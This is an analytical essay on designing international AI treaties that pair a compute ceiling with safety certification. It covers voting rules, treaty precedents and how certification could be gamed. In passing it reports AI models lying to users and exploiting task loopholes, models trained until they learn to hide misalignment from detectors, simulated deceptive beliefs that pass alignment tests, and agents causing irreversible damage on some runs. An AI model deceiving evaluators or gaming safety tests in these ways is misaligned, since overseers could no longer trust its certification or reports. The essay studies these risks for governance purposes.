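Most drafters who say how a ceiling would be revised choose a milestone, such as Miotti's "compelling evidence" or MIRI's list of conditions for ending its ban. A milestone ties the ceiling to the reason for having it, but governments must write the condition before anyone has the method it describes. If the wording is vague, they will argue about whether the condition holds instead of whether to raise the ceiling. For a more exact milestone, one team could deliberately train hidden aims into some of its test models, and a second team, which does not know what the aims are, would have to find at least 19 out of 20 for the ceiling to rise. American and Chinese observers could agree on the score, but a team that found 19 could still have a true success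 rate of only about 75%. Auditors might also become good at finding the sort of aim that people plant in exercises but remain bad at finding the sort that arises by accident.

A safe record is easier to define. The states might agree to raise the ceiling if fifteen certified systems operate at the tier below for two years without a serious incident. By the same reasoning that applies to safety tests, those thirty system-years would show only that the chance of a serious incident is below about 10% per system per year. To get the figure below 1%, the same fifteen systems would have to run for twenty years. Everyone who wanted a higher ceiling would also have a reason not to report incidents. A record is more useful for lowering a ceiling, because one serious incident is strong evidence that the ceiling is too high. A treaty could lower the ceiling automatically after an incident and keep it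 there until investigators had explained what happened.

An unconditional vote is the most flexible trigger. Governments could consider unemployment, military competition or public opinion, which no technical milestone covers. They could also raise the ceiling without new evidence, or trade their votes for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. The operative articles of the MIRI draft leave revisions to this kind of decision.

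Companies could plan their data centres around ceiling changes that happen on fixed dates. Fixed dates work poorly for raising the ceiling, since nobody knows when safety research will succeed, but they work well for lowering it, because algorithmic progress has so far continued every year. States could agree in advance to cut the ceiling by a factor of three each January and meet only if they want to change the schedule.

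Fixed dates also help to force reviews. Miotti wants the member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the ceiling. The MIRI draft has a conference every three years, though its Technical Body can propose new thresholds between conferences. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. At a tenfold annual rate, an unrevised ceiling would be about one and a half times too high after two months, ten times after a year and a thousand times after three years. Annual meetings are therefore too infrequent for routine lowering, though they may be frequent enough to consider a rise.

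### Experts or governments

Routine cuts to the ceiling are mostly a technical matter, and a body of experts could make them quickly. Raising it involves a judgement about how much risk to accept, which governments would be reluctant to leave to unelected officials. But a government whose own companies are waiting to build larger models is not a neutral judge of whether their safety methods work. An expert panel could therefore decide whether the evidence meets the standard, and governments could then decide whether to raise the ceiling, but only if the panel had approved the evidence.

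Scholefield and colleagues give the whole task to AI safety institutes, which already employ people who test advanced models. They list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The proposal has no voting rule, but if each member had one vote and China joined as an eighth, the United States and its allies could outvote it on every revision.

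The institutes would also depend on one another's results. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. If the British institute voted on whether American models had a good enough record to justify a higher ceiling, it would rely largely on the American institute's tests. Mutual recognition of results works among allies but probably wouldn't work between rivals.

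The MIRI draft keeps governments closer to the decision through the American and Chinese vetoes. In an emergency, however, the head of the Technical Body can change a FLOP threshold immediately, without asking either government. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. This would allow a fast response to something like the invention of the transformer, but the change would last beyond a month only if both governments accepted by then that the danger was real.

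### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how states can change the numbers in a treaty without renegotiating it. Ordinarily, a treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years or never happen. Article 2 provides a faster route, called an adjustment, for chemicals the treaty already controls.

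Under the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting substances, the parties assess their limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which advise but do not vote. The parties must receive any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. The international whaling convention, by contrast, lets a member opt out of a new limit by objecting to it.

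The parties have used adjustments to speed up their original plans. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996 for developed countries. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still requires an amendment and ratification.

Three differences would matter for AI. The Montreal timetable takes at least a year from proposal to effect, during which an AI ceiling might become three or ten times too high. The amount of ozone a kilogram of CFC destroys does not change from year to year, so the limits did not become looser while the parties negotiated. And the parties have used adjustments almost entirely to tighten the rules. A state that loses such a vote has to replace some refrigerators sooner than it wanted, but a state outvoted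 on raising an AI ceiling has to watch other countries build systems it believes could cause a catastrophe, and it may well leave the treaty instead.

The protocol's voting rule could be adapted so that changing an AI treaty's ceilings required a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without. If only the United States and China had frontier developers, both would have to agree, so each would effectively have a veto. The protocol originally required instead that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be half of the world's AI chips, and any country that owned more than half could block a change alone.

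### The European Union's rebuttable threshold

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but does not need permission to train it.

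The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, it may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply unless it convinces the Commission. In a treaty with a default ceiling, the same rule would amount to certification. However, an applicant under a treaty would have to make its case before training began, whereas a developer under the EU rule can do so with a trained model.

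The Commission can also place a model below the Act's threshold in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of larger models in the category, considering factors such as the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, and after six months its developer can ask the Commission to reconsider if there are new reasons. This lets the Commission respond to algorithmic progress without changing the threshold, by designating only the few efficient models that cause concern. A treaty could do the same and avoid some of the burden on ordinary computer users, but inspectors would first have to know that the small models existed.

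Changing the number itself is fairly easy. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change as a delegated act, a type of regulation that skips the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. A ceiling that began at 10^25 when the Act entered into force in August 2024 and fell at the threefold yearly rate would have been about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later.

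Under the European procedure, a change takes effect unless someone blocks it, whereas the MIRI draft requires both powers to accept any lasting change. The European rule depends on institutions that an AI treaty would lack. The Commission can act quickly because Parliament and the Council can revoke its power, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The United States and China share no court that either would trust with such a case.

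### What holds if nobody agrees

Under a consensus rule, a state that wants a looser ceiling in FLOP can get one by refusing to lower it, because a fixed ceiling permits more capable models over time. Negotiators tend to treat consensus as the cautious option because no state can loosen the rules by itself. That is true of a treaty that limits warheads, where a fixed number keeps its meaning. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects their agreement, the MIRI draft, from short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, but it also lets either power block a cut.

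The effect depends on what the treaty provides for in a deadlock. The table shows the largest model that a developer could lawfully build after three years without any agreement, if the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP. Model size is measured by the compute the model would have needed at the start of the three years.

| Rule in a deadlock | Ceiling after three years | Largest lawful model if progress is threefold a year | Largest lawful model if progress is tenfold a year |
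|---|---|---|---|
| The number stays the same | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
| The number falls threefold a year on an agreed schedule | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| The ceiling expires after a year | None | No limit | No limit |

An agreed schedule of cuts is the best protection, but it fails if the states underestimate how fast the ceiling needs to fall. Under the Montreal Protocol, limits fall on dates the parties have already accepted, and the parties need to meet only if they want to speed up the cuts. With such a schedule, a state that wants a looser ceiling has to persuade the others, as a default ceiling is meant to require.

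The voting rule can also differ for cuts and for rises. A treaty might let a simple majority of an expert body lower the ceiling, but require approval from the panel, two-thirds of the states, and both the United States and China to raise it. An easy rule for cuts is open to abuse, because a country that has fallen behind in AI would benefit from a low ceiling whether or not the danger was real. If half the members had no frontier developers, a simple majority could stop the leading companies while losing little itself. The leading states would probably refuse to join on those terms, or would demand a limit on how far the expert body could lower the ceiling, such as a factor of ten a year. At the sixtyfold rate, a tenfold cut would leave the ceiling six times too high after the first year.

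## Why not simply ban, or simply license?

A treaty that combines a ceiling with certification needs inspectors who can find forbidden training runs and reviewers who can judge whether a system is safe. A plain ban would be simpler, because it needs only the inspectors. A licensing system would spare states the argument over what to forbid by default. The case for the combined design has five premises:

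1. Inspectors can check a ceiling now.
2. Reviewers cannot yet certify that very capable systems are safe.
3. They may learn how to do so.
4. States will refuse or break a treaty that gives them no way to build more capable systems.
5. The prospect of a certificate will draw money and talent into safety research.

The current state of inspection and safety testing is a reason to prefer a ceiling to ordinary licensing. The reasons to prefer certification to a plain ban are that testing may improve, states have to be persuaded to sign, and the possibility of certification gives an incentive for research.

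### How well the premises hold up

Inspectors could check large training runs fairly well, though small hidden clusters would be harder to find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, Scher (2025) is unsure how inspectors would verify the draft's ban on research. He estimates that the top AI companies employ 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and that the total is perhaps 100,000 with chip companies and others included. Inspectors could interview these people, put auditors inside companies and rely on whistleblowers. If AI systems did most of the research, however, inspectors would have to detect models being used for it, which Scher thinks would be much harder. A plain ban has the same weakness, and a licensing authority would also have to find unlicensed runs.

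When discussing whether reviewers can certify safety, Scher and colleagues point to the failures of existing models. In 2025, users could get around a model's restrictions with carefully written prompts, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite their developers' efforts. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to the Free Press Journal. But certification is difficult only for very capable systems, since evaluators can already show that a weak model couldn't do serious harm. Ideally the ceiling would be at the point where they can no longer show this, but nobody knows where that is.

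It is very uncertain whether reviewers will ever learn to certify systems above that point. One hope is that AI will do the alignment research. OpenAI has disbanded a team that had this goal, but it remains a focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues think early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, or too untrustworthy to use. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them is more dangerous. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining. A ceiling would give researchers more time but might forbid the systems that could help them most.

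There is little direct evidence about whether states would reject a treaty whose capability ceiling could never be raised, because no government has yet had to decide on one. Scher thinks the money at stake will be an obstacle. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's value is rough, but the difference is enormous. Scher argues, however, that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a state gains nothing by building one. This argument will persuade only governments that think misalignment is likely, and he concedes that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous in the way that nuclear and chemical weapons are.

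Certification helps most when governments disagree about how hard alignment is. A government that thinks it is easy can sign because it expects its companies to qualify soon, and one that thinks it is hard can sign because it expects nobody to qualify for a long time. One of them will be wrong, and may then want to change the treaty.

Amodei describes a mild version of the research incentive that already exists. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may cite the practice to fit in, which would give competitors a false impression of how much it matters.

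A certificate would be a much larger reward, because its holder could sell a system that nobody else may build. But it would reward companies for passing the review by any means, including studying the reviewers' tests. Companies might also become more secretive. Today, a company that finds a way to show its models are safe loses little by publishing it, but if that method were the only way past a ceiling, publishing it would let competitors through as well. A treaty could require certificate holders to publish their methods, but this would reduce the reward.

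### The case for a plain ban

The MIRI agreement comes with the most detailed case for a halt, and it gives companies no regular way to earn permission for a more capable general-purpose model.

MIRI's main argument is that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher compares this to driving toward a cliff in fog, when the driver cannot see the edge. OpenAI's experience with perplexity scores supports this argument.

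Scher and colleagues think governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Waiting would also let more chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. Licensing would not solve the problem, because regulators and international standards bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either.

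Some advocates of a halt think it would be justified even if the chance of human extinction were only 10%. Governments already require strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. These advocates also argue that the halt should be able to last for decades, because a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but not enough, and governments could always end a longer halt early. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

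New models are unpredictable, which is a good reason for a low ceiling, but it doesn't rule out certification in small steps. If each certificate allowed only twice as much compute as the last, each new model would probably be less surprising than one trained with a hundred times as much. Small steps would not remove the danger, since Pachocki expects new abilities to appear within a narrow range of scores. Reviewers would also have to recognise a dangerous ability while the model was still safe enough to test.

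### Exempting one trusted project

Another option is to keep the ban for everyone except one international project, such as the MAGIC consortium in Miotti and Wasil's policy paper. One critic argued that if the ceiling is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will resent the consortium's privilege. The critic added that if the ceiling is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, the danger applies to the consortium too, because an AI that escapes from an international laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a company. The critic also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that lets a "more responsible" group build something it considers too dangerous for everyone else.

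The critic is right that good security does not make an AI aligned, but the number of projects also affects the risk. Suppose each project to build a very powerful system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, if ten companies try, and 5% if only the consortium does. An exemption for the consortium would remove most of the risk in this example, though anyone who agrees with MIRI would still find the remaining 5% unacceptable. A single project would also have less reason to hurry, and governments could guard it better against theft.

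Unlike an exemption, a certificate depends on evidence about the system and not on who built it. If the review is weak, that difference largely disappears, and the certificate becomes an exemption for whichever company is best at passing the review.

### Certification without a ceiling

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries' regulation rather than companies or AI projects, and would not forbid any level of capability. It would be modelled partly on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

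International sanctions often fail because each state would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own access to markets. States could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The scheme would also avoid inspections by rival states, because each country's own regulators would deal with its companies, and countries with leading AI companies could design those regulators to protect industry secrets. Countries with few regulators of their own could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

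The scheme depends on governments agreeing on minimum standards, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Governments could probably agree on rules for information security or tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but they could not write a standard for aligning superintelligence, because nobody knows what it should require. A certified state could therefore follow every rule and still license a catastrophic system. The scheme also doesn't cover AI that governments build for their militaries and intelligence services, which Trager and colleagues expect to be harder to control. And the threat of lost trade might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to be worth more than its exports.

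Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

The concern about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The concern is a weaker objection to a treaty that China also signed and that inspectors could verify. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep a halt short, but a halt that ended with safe AI would only delay them. Amodei's position therefore depends mostly on his belief that companies can build AI safely. He thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small".

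Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

Amodei has moved closer to supporting a capability ceiling during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive regulation might be necessary later. By November he also wanted a waiting period and capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he compares mandatory rules for AI to those for aviation and medicines. He would let American states set stricter rules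 than the federal government. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules.

Amodei's capability thresholds would amount to a default ceiling in one country, so he and MIRI disagree largely about where the ceiling belongs. MIRI would forbid new frontier models now, while Amodei would let companies continue until an agency found their safeguards inadequate.

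### The case against any ceiling

A ceiling would delay any benefits from the systems it forbids. Amodei expects AI to bring great progress in medicine and science and in reducing poverty. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would mean giving up some of these benefits and America's lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would immediately prevent every death. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A thirty-year halt would have to reduce it by about 20 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt would have to reduce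 the risk by about 2 points. Counting future generations, who would never exist if humanity became extinct, makes a long halt much easier to justify.

So a 10% risk does not settle how long a halt should last. People who expect enormous benefits from AI have more reason to want a ceiling that can rise as soon as doing so is safe.

The other main objection is that regulation could give officials and large companies too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that companies with "armies of lawyers" would end up writing the rules meant for them and keeping competitors out. Both comments appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier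 companies, so smaller ones would face them only if they tried to catch up.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also think having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects many companies to have similar systems, none of them overwhelmingly powerful.

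The objection about power is more serious for a ceiling with certification than for a plain ban. A ban gives inspectors a great deal of power but gives nobody a superior AI system. With certification, the first company to get a certificate would be the only one allowed to use the world's most capable system, and it would have legal protection from competitors. Under ordinary licensing, several companies would be more likely to reach the same level at about the same time.

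### How the choice depends on beliefs about alignment

The value of a safety review depends on how many of the systems developers submit are safe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, and reviewers pass 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, and reviewers certify 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. If alignment is easy and 900 of the systems are safe, reviewers certify 855 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so about 1% of certified systems are unsafe. If alignment is hard and only 100 are safe, they certify 95 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones, so almost half of certified systems are unsafe. To reduce that share to 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 99.9% of unsafe systems. If reviewers cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones, certified systems are just as likely to be unsafe as submitted ones.

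| Belief about alignment | Licensing | Ceiling with certification | Plain ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and reviewers can check it | Best: most systems pass and people get the benefits soon | Similar results, with some delay | Worst: prevents useful systems for little gain in safety |
| Hard, but reviewers can learn to check it | Risky until the methods exist, because the authority must decide without them | Best: stops development until the methods exist, then allows it | Safe, but may continue after researchers have solved the problem |
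| Reviewers cannot check it at any useful date | Worst: licences are no evidence of safety | A ban in practice, if reviewers refuse everyone | Best, if the danger is serious |

Even if alignment is easy, reviewers may be unable to check that a system is aligned. If most systems are safe but nobody can prove it, a default ceiling would block them all. Licensing would do better in that case, but only by luck. The ranking also assumes that countries obey the rules, and it does not address whether the United States and China could agree on any of these options.

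If reviewers can never check alignment, the combined design is a ban with an exemption that no system can legitimately obtain. A government might sign because it expected its companies to qualify, and companies might spend years preparing for a review that nobody could pass. This is worse than an explicit ban if disappointed governments leave the treaty or pressure reviewers into approving systems that the reviewers don't understand.

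Supporters of conditional limits disagree on whether to accept this. Scher and colleagues do, since they are prepared for the halt to last decades. They also warn that leaders may have to choose between the risk of a secret project building superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Hubinger also accepted it when he suggested setting impossible conditions as a way to get a full stop.

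Pachocki's proposal would also keep developers below the first limit indefinitely if nobody found a better way to monitor AI. Altman and Brockman's version is less strict, because it would also let the limits rise with human ability. Amodei says in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he gives no test for when this promise would apply.

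## Could the exception wear down the ceiling?

A treaty's ceiling could stop working without any state breaking the rules or voting to raise it. Developers might keep applying for certification until a dangerous system passed by luck. Reviewers might relax their standards under pressure, or certify a whole class of systems instead of examining each one. Certified systems might speed up research that helps other developers build dangerous systems below the ceiling. The review might instead be so strict, or so easy to block, that nothing passes and states leave the treaty.

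### Applying until a system passes

Every review makes mistakes, so a developer whose system failed may gain by resubmitting it. The numbers here are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often a safety review of advanced AI would be wrong. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that the review catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. If developers submit each system only once, about 1.2% of certified systems are dangerous.

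Suppose a developer may submit the same system up to five times, and the review's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. The chance that a dangerous system fails all five times is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so about 41 of the 100 dangerous systems eventually pass. Almost all the safe systems also pass, and the dangerous share of certified systems rises to about 4.4%.

The risk also grows with the number of certificates. The chance that at least one of ten certified systems is dangerous is 11% if developers get one attempt to certify each system and 36% if they get five.

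| Attempts allowed for each system | Dangerous share of certified systems | Chance that at least one of ten is dangerous | Safe systems that never pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 11% | 5% |
| Two, independent | 2.1% | 19% | 0.25% |
| Five, independent | 4.4% | 36% | Almost none |
| Unlimited, until every system passes | 10% | 65% | None |

Real attempts would not be independent. If the review misses a danger because no test looks for it, it will miss that danger on every attempt and catch the other dangers every time. Extra attempts then leave the dangerous share at 1.2%.

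Some mistakes do come from chance, however, because a model can behave differently each time it does the same task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 2,128 runs in which nine models could have done irreversible damage. Models from all six families did some damage, but no task produced it on every run. The most capable models did damage on only one task in twenty, and on that task they failed about half the time. A model that failed a test half the time would have a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts if each attempt were a single run. If it had to pass ten runs in each attempt, the chance would be about 0.5%.

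A developer that learns from each rejection can do much better than chance at passing certification. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI and the test for misalignment is right 90% of the time. If developers train a model until it passes, they probably teach it to hide its misalignment, so the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead discard each failed model and train a new one from a different idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

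By the same logic, in the example with five attempts, the dangerous share stays at 1.2% if the developer submits a new system each time. If it adjusts the same system until it passes, the share could rise to 10%, as in the last row of the table. One commenter on the post pointed out that training ideas are not independent either. Alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work, or so hard that almost none do, in which case starting again would not help.

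Most developers would do something in between. After OpenAI's security incidents in 2026, *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars, recommended a "rewind-fix-check loop". The developer goes back to the point where training went wrong, tries a better method, tests the result under severe pressure and repeats until the result is good enough. This is sensible engineering, but if the tests stay the same, the loop gradually turns into training against them. Redwood Research argues that developers can put only a limited amount of pressure on a fixed set of safety measures. If developers select too hard, models drift in ways the measures don't detect.

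Reviewers can correct for repeated attempts if they know how many there have been. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a company that searches through 100 updated versions of a model, each slightly more harmful than the rules allow. In 97.5% of trials, reusing the same test without correction let at least one version pass. Dividing the permitted error rate among the 100 versions reduced this to 3.0%. Their procedure treats a repaired model as a new attempt that generally needs new test data.

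The figures for ten certified systems also assume that the systems are independent. If one company built all ten with the same method, they might share a flaw. In the extreme case, the chance that any of them is dangerous falls from 11% to 1.2%, but if one is dangerous, all ten are.

### Standards that slip

Reviewers would face pressure from companies that had already spent billions of dollars on a system and from governments that wanted to use it. Suppose that pressure makes the review miss 30% of dangerous systems instead of 10%. Then 3.4% of certified systems are dangerous even if each developer applies only once, and the chance that at least one of ten certified systems is dangerous is 29%. Earlier approvals would also become precedents, because a company could fairly ask why reviewers had refused a system no worse than one they had passed.

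The certification standard can change a great deal even if the test stays the same. A strict reviewer asks whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough, while a lenient one asks whether it shows that the system is dangerous. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's score has fallen by 0.20 when the limit is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The lenient reviewer would release the model 56% of the time, and the strict one less than 0.1% of the time. Worse evidence makes the lenient standard easier to pass, so a company with a dangerous system would benefit from small, noisy tests.

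The audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose would allow reviewers to ask either question. If a treaty required only that reviewers find the risk "acceptable", they could start with the strict question and drift to the lenient one as applications piled up.

A fixed standard may also become weaker as models adapt to it. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated generations of models whose success depended on alignment tests. Each model held a set of "beliefs", some of which scored well on the tests but were harmful in the world. When a tenth of the available beliefs were designed to be deceptive in this way, about a third of those in the final population were deceptive. Deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed and new beliefs kept appearing. The simulation is very simple, and real models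 don't reproduce or hold separate beliefs like this. But the concern applies to a treaty with several tiers, in which companies would build each generation from systems that passed the last review.

### One certificate for many systems

Case-by-case review is slow, so companies would soon ask for class certificates. For example, one might cover every model a company trains with up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP using an approved method. Reviewers might welcome this if they had already examined several similar systems and had a long queue.

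Evidence from one system may not apply to its whole class. Zhang and colleagues' basic guarantee covers a single model that the developer froze before the test. Under the same assumed numbers, suppose reviewers examine one system and certify nine others with it. If the nine resemble the examined system no more than other candidates do, the chance that at least one of the ten is dangerous is about 62%, compared with 11% when reviewers examine all ten. The risk is much lower if the systems are nearly identical, so a treaty needs a limit on how much a certified system may differ from the one reviewers examined.

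A broad class certificate in effect raises the ceiling for the companies that hold it. If the treaty requires a vote of the member states to raise the ceiling but lets the reviewing body issue class certificates, companies will apply to the reviewing body instead. The states could prevent this by requiring the same vote for class certificates, but approvals would then be slower.

### Certified systems that speed up other work

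A certified system could weaken the ceiling even if it were perfectly safe. If a system above the ceiling finds more efficient training methods, other developers can use them to build more capable models without exceeding the ceiling. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" at the company, and its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, according to the Free Press Journal.

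Suppose the states cut the ceiling to a third of its level every year to match algorithmic progress, and certified systems then double the yearly rate of progress from threefold to sixfold. The ceiling would be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. Developers could also train smaller models on the certified system's answers. Aguirre's rules would count the compute behind those answers, but inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from.

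A certificate could forbid the developer from using the system for research that makes AI more capable. But inspectors would struggle to distinguish such research from safety work, since a better training method may serve both. A condition strict enough to keep new methods from spreading would also give up some of the help that AI might provide with alignment.

### Why treaties have escape clauses

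Governments often write exceptions into treaties because a state that can bend a rule temporarily has less reason to leave. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models this for trade. Two countries benefit from keeping their tariffs low, but in some years a government faces intense pressure from its firms to protect them. An escape clause lets it suspend its promises for a while if it accepts a penalty. It then returns to cooperation, and the other country does not retaliate.

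A government's choice depends on three quantities. B is what it would gain this year by breaking its promise, k is the cost of using the exception, and K is the highest cost at which it would still rather use the exception and stay in the agreement than leave for good.

Suppose, in made-up units, that K is 10 and that B is 2 in a normal year and 30 in a crisis. If k is 1, the government uses the exception every year, and the agreement achieves very little. If k is 5, it keeps its promises in normal years and uses the exception in a crisis. If k is 12, it leaves the agreement in the first crisis. The best k is therefore high enough to discourage routine use and low enough that a government under pressure prefers using the exception to leaving.

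In Rosendorff and Milner's model, no outside body has to collect the payment. A government that wants other governments to keep cooperating pays openly, and the institution only confirms the payment.

In an AI treaty, the main burden of using the exception would be passing the review, which includes safety research, delay and disclosure to inspectors. If the review became easy, it would have the same effect as an escape clause that is easy to use. Users also look for the easiest exception available. Trade rules offer a formal escape clause, but also let a government impose duties on goods that foreign firms sell below fair value. These duties are usually easier to obtain, and governments invoked the rule more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. An AI treaty with a demanding safety review and a lenient research permit would probably lead to many applications for research permits.

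In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) consider governments that know their own political pressures while other governments don't. Such a government can exaggerate those pressures to justify an exception. AI developers would have a similar advantage, because they know more than the reviewers about their systems' failures.

Flexibility can also come from a time limit. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states use agreements of limited duration as insurance against changes in what an agreement is worth to them. In a random sample of treaties, she found that states were more likely to set a time limit when they were more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less likely when a time limit was burdensome. AI progress is very uncertain, so her theory would predict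 strong demand for some way to reconsider a treaty.

The analogy with trade is weaker in two respects. A tariff can end after a year, but a certified system continues to exist, and its developers keep what they learned from building it. Rosendorff and Milner also note that some arms control agreements, such as those the US and the Soviet Union made to limit strategic arms, had no escape clause. An AI treaty would resemble arms control in the harm a violation could do, but companies would lobby for exceptions as they do in trade.

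### Rules that would keep the exception narrow

The treaty could limit the number of attempts. Two seems a reasonable limit under the table's assumed numbers, because a second attempt lets through nearly all the safe systems the review wrongly rejected, though it also almost doubles the dangerous share. Attempts are hard to count, since a company can make small changes to a system and call it new, or rehearse privately many times before it applies. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) shows that a developer can potentially tailor its model to any finite test it has seen. Writing a new test for each attempt would solve this, but it is expensive. College entrance examiners in the United States reduce the cost by testing everyone at once, and needed only seven versions to test 1.8 million students in 2017. Reviewers could likewise hold a few examination dates a year,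 which would also limit attempts.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of safety are more useful in training and others should be held back. Anthropic researchers did both in an experiment on correcting alignment failures. For each failure, they optimized for three to five benchmarks and held others back. A treaty could publish some of its tests to help developers and keep the rest secret.

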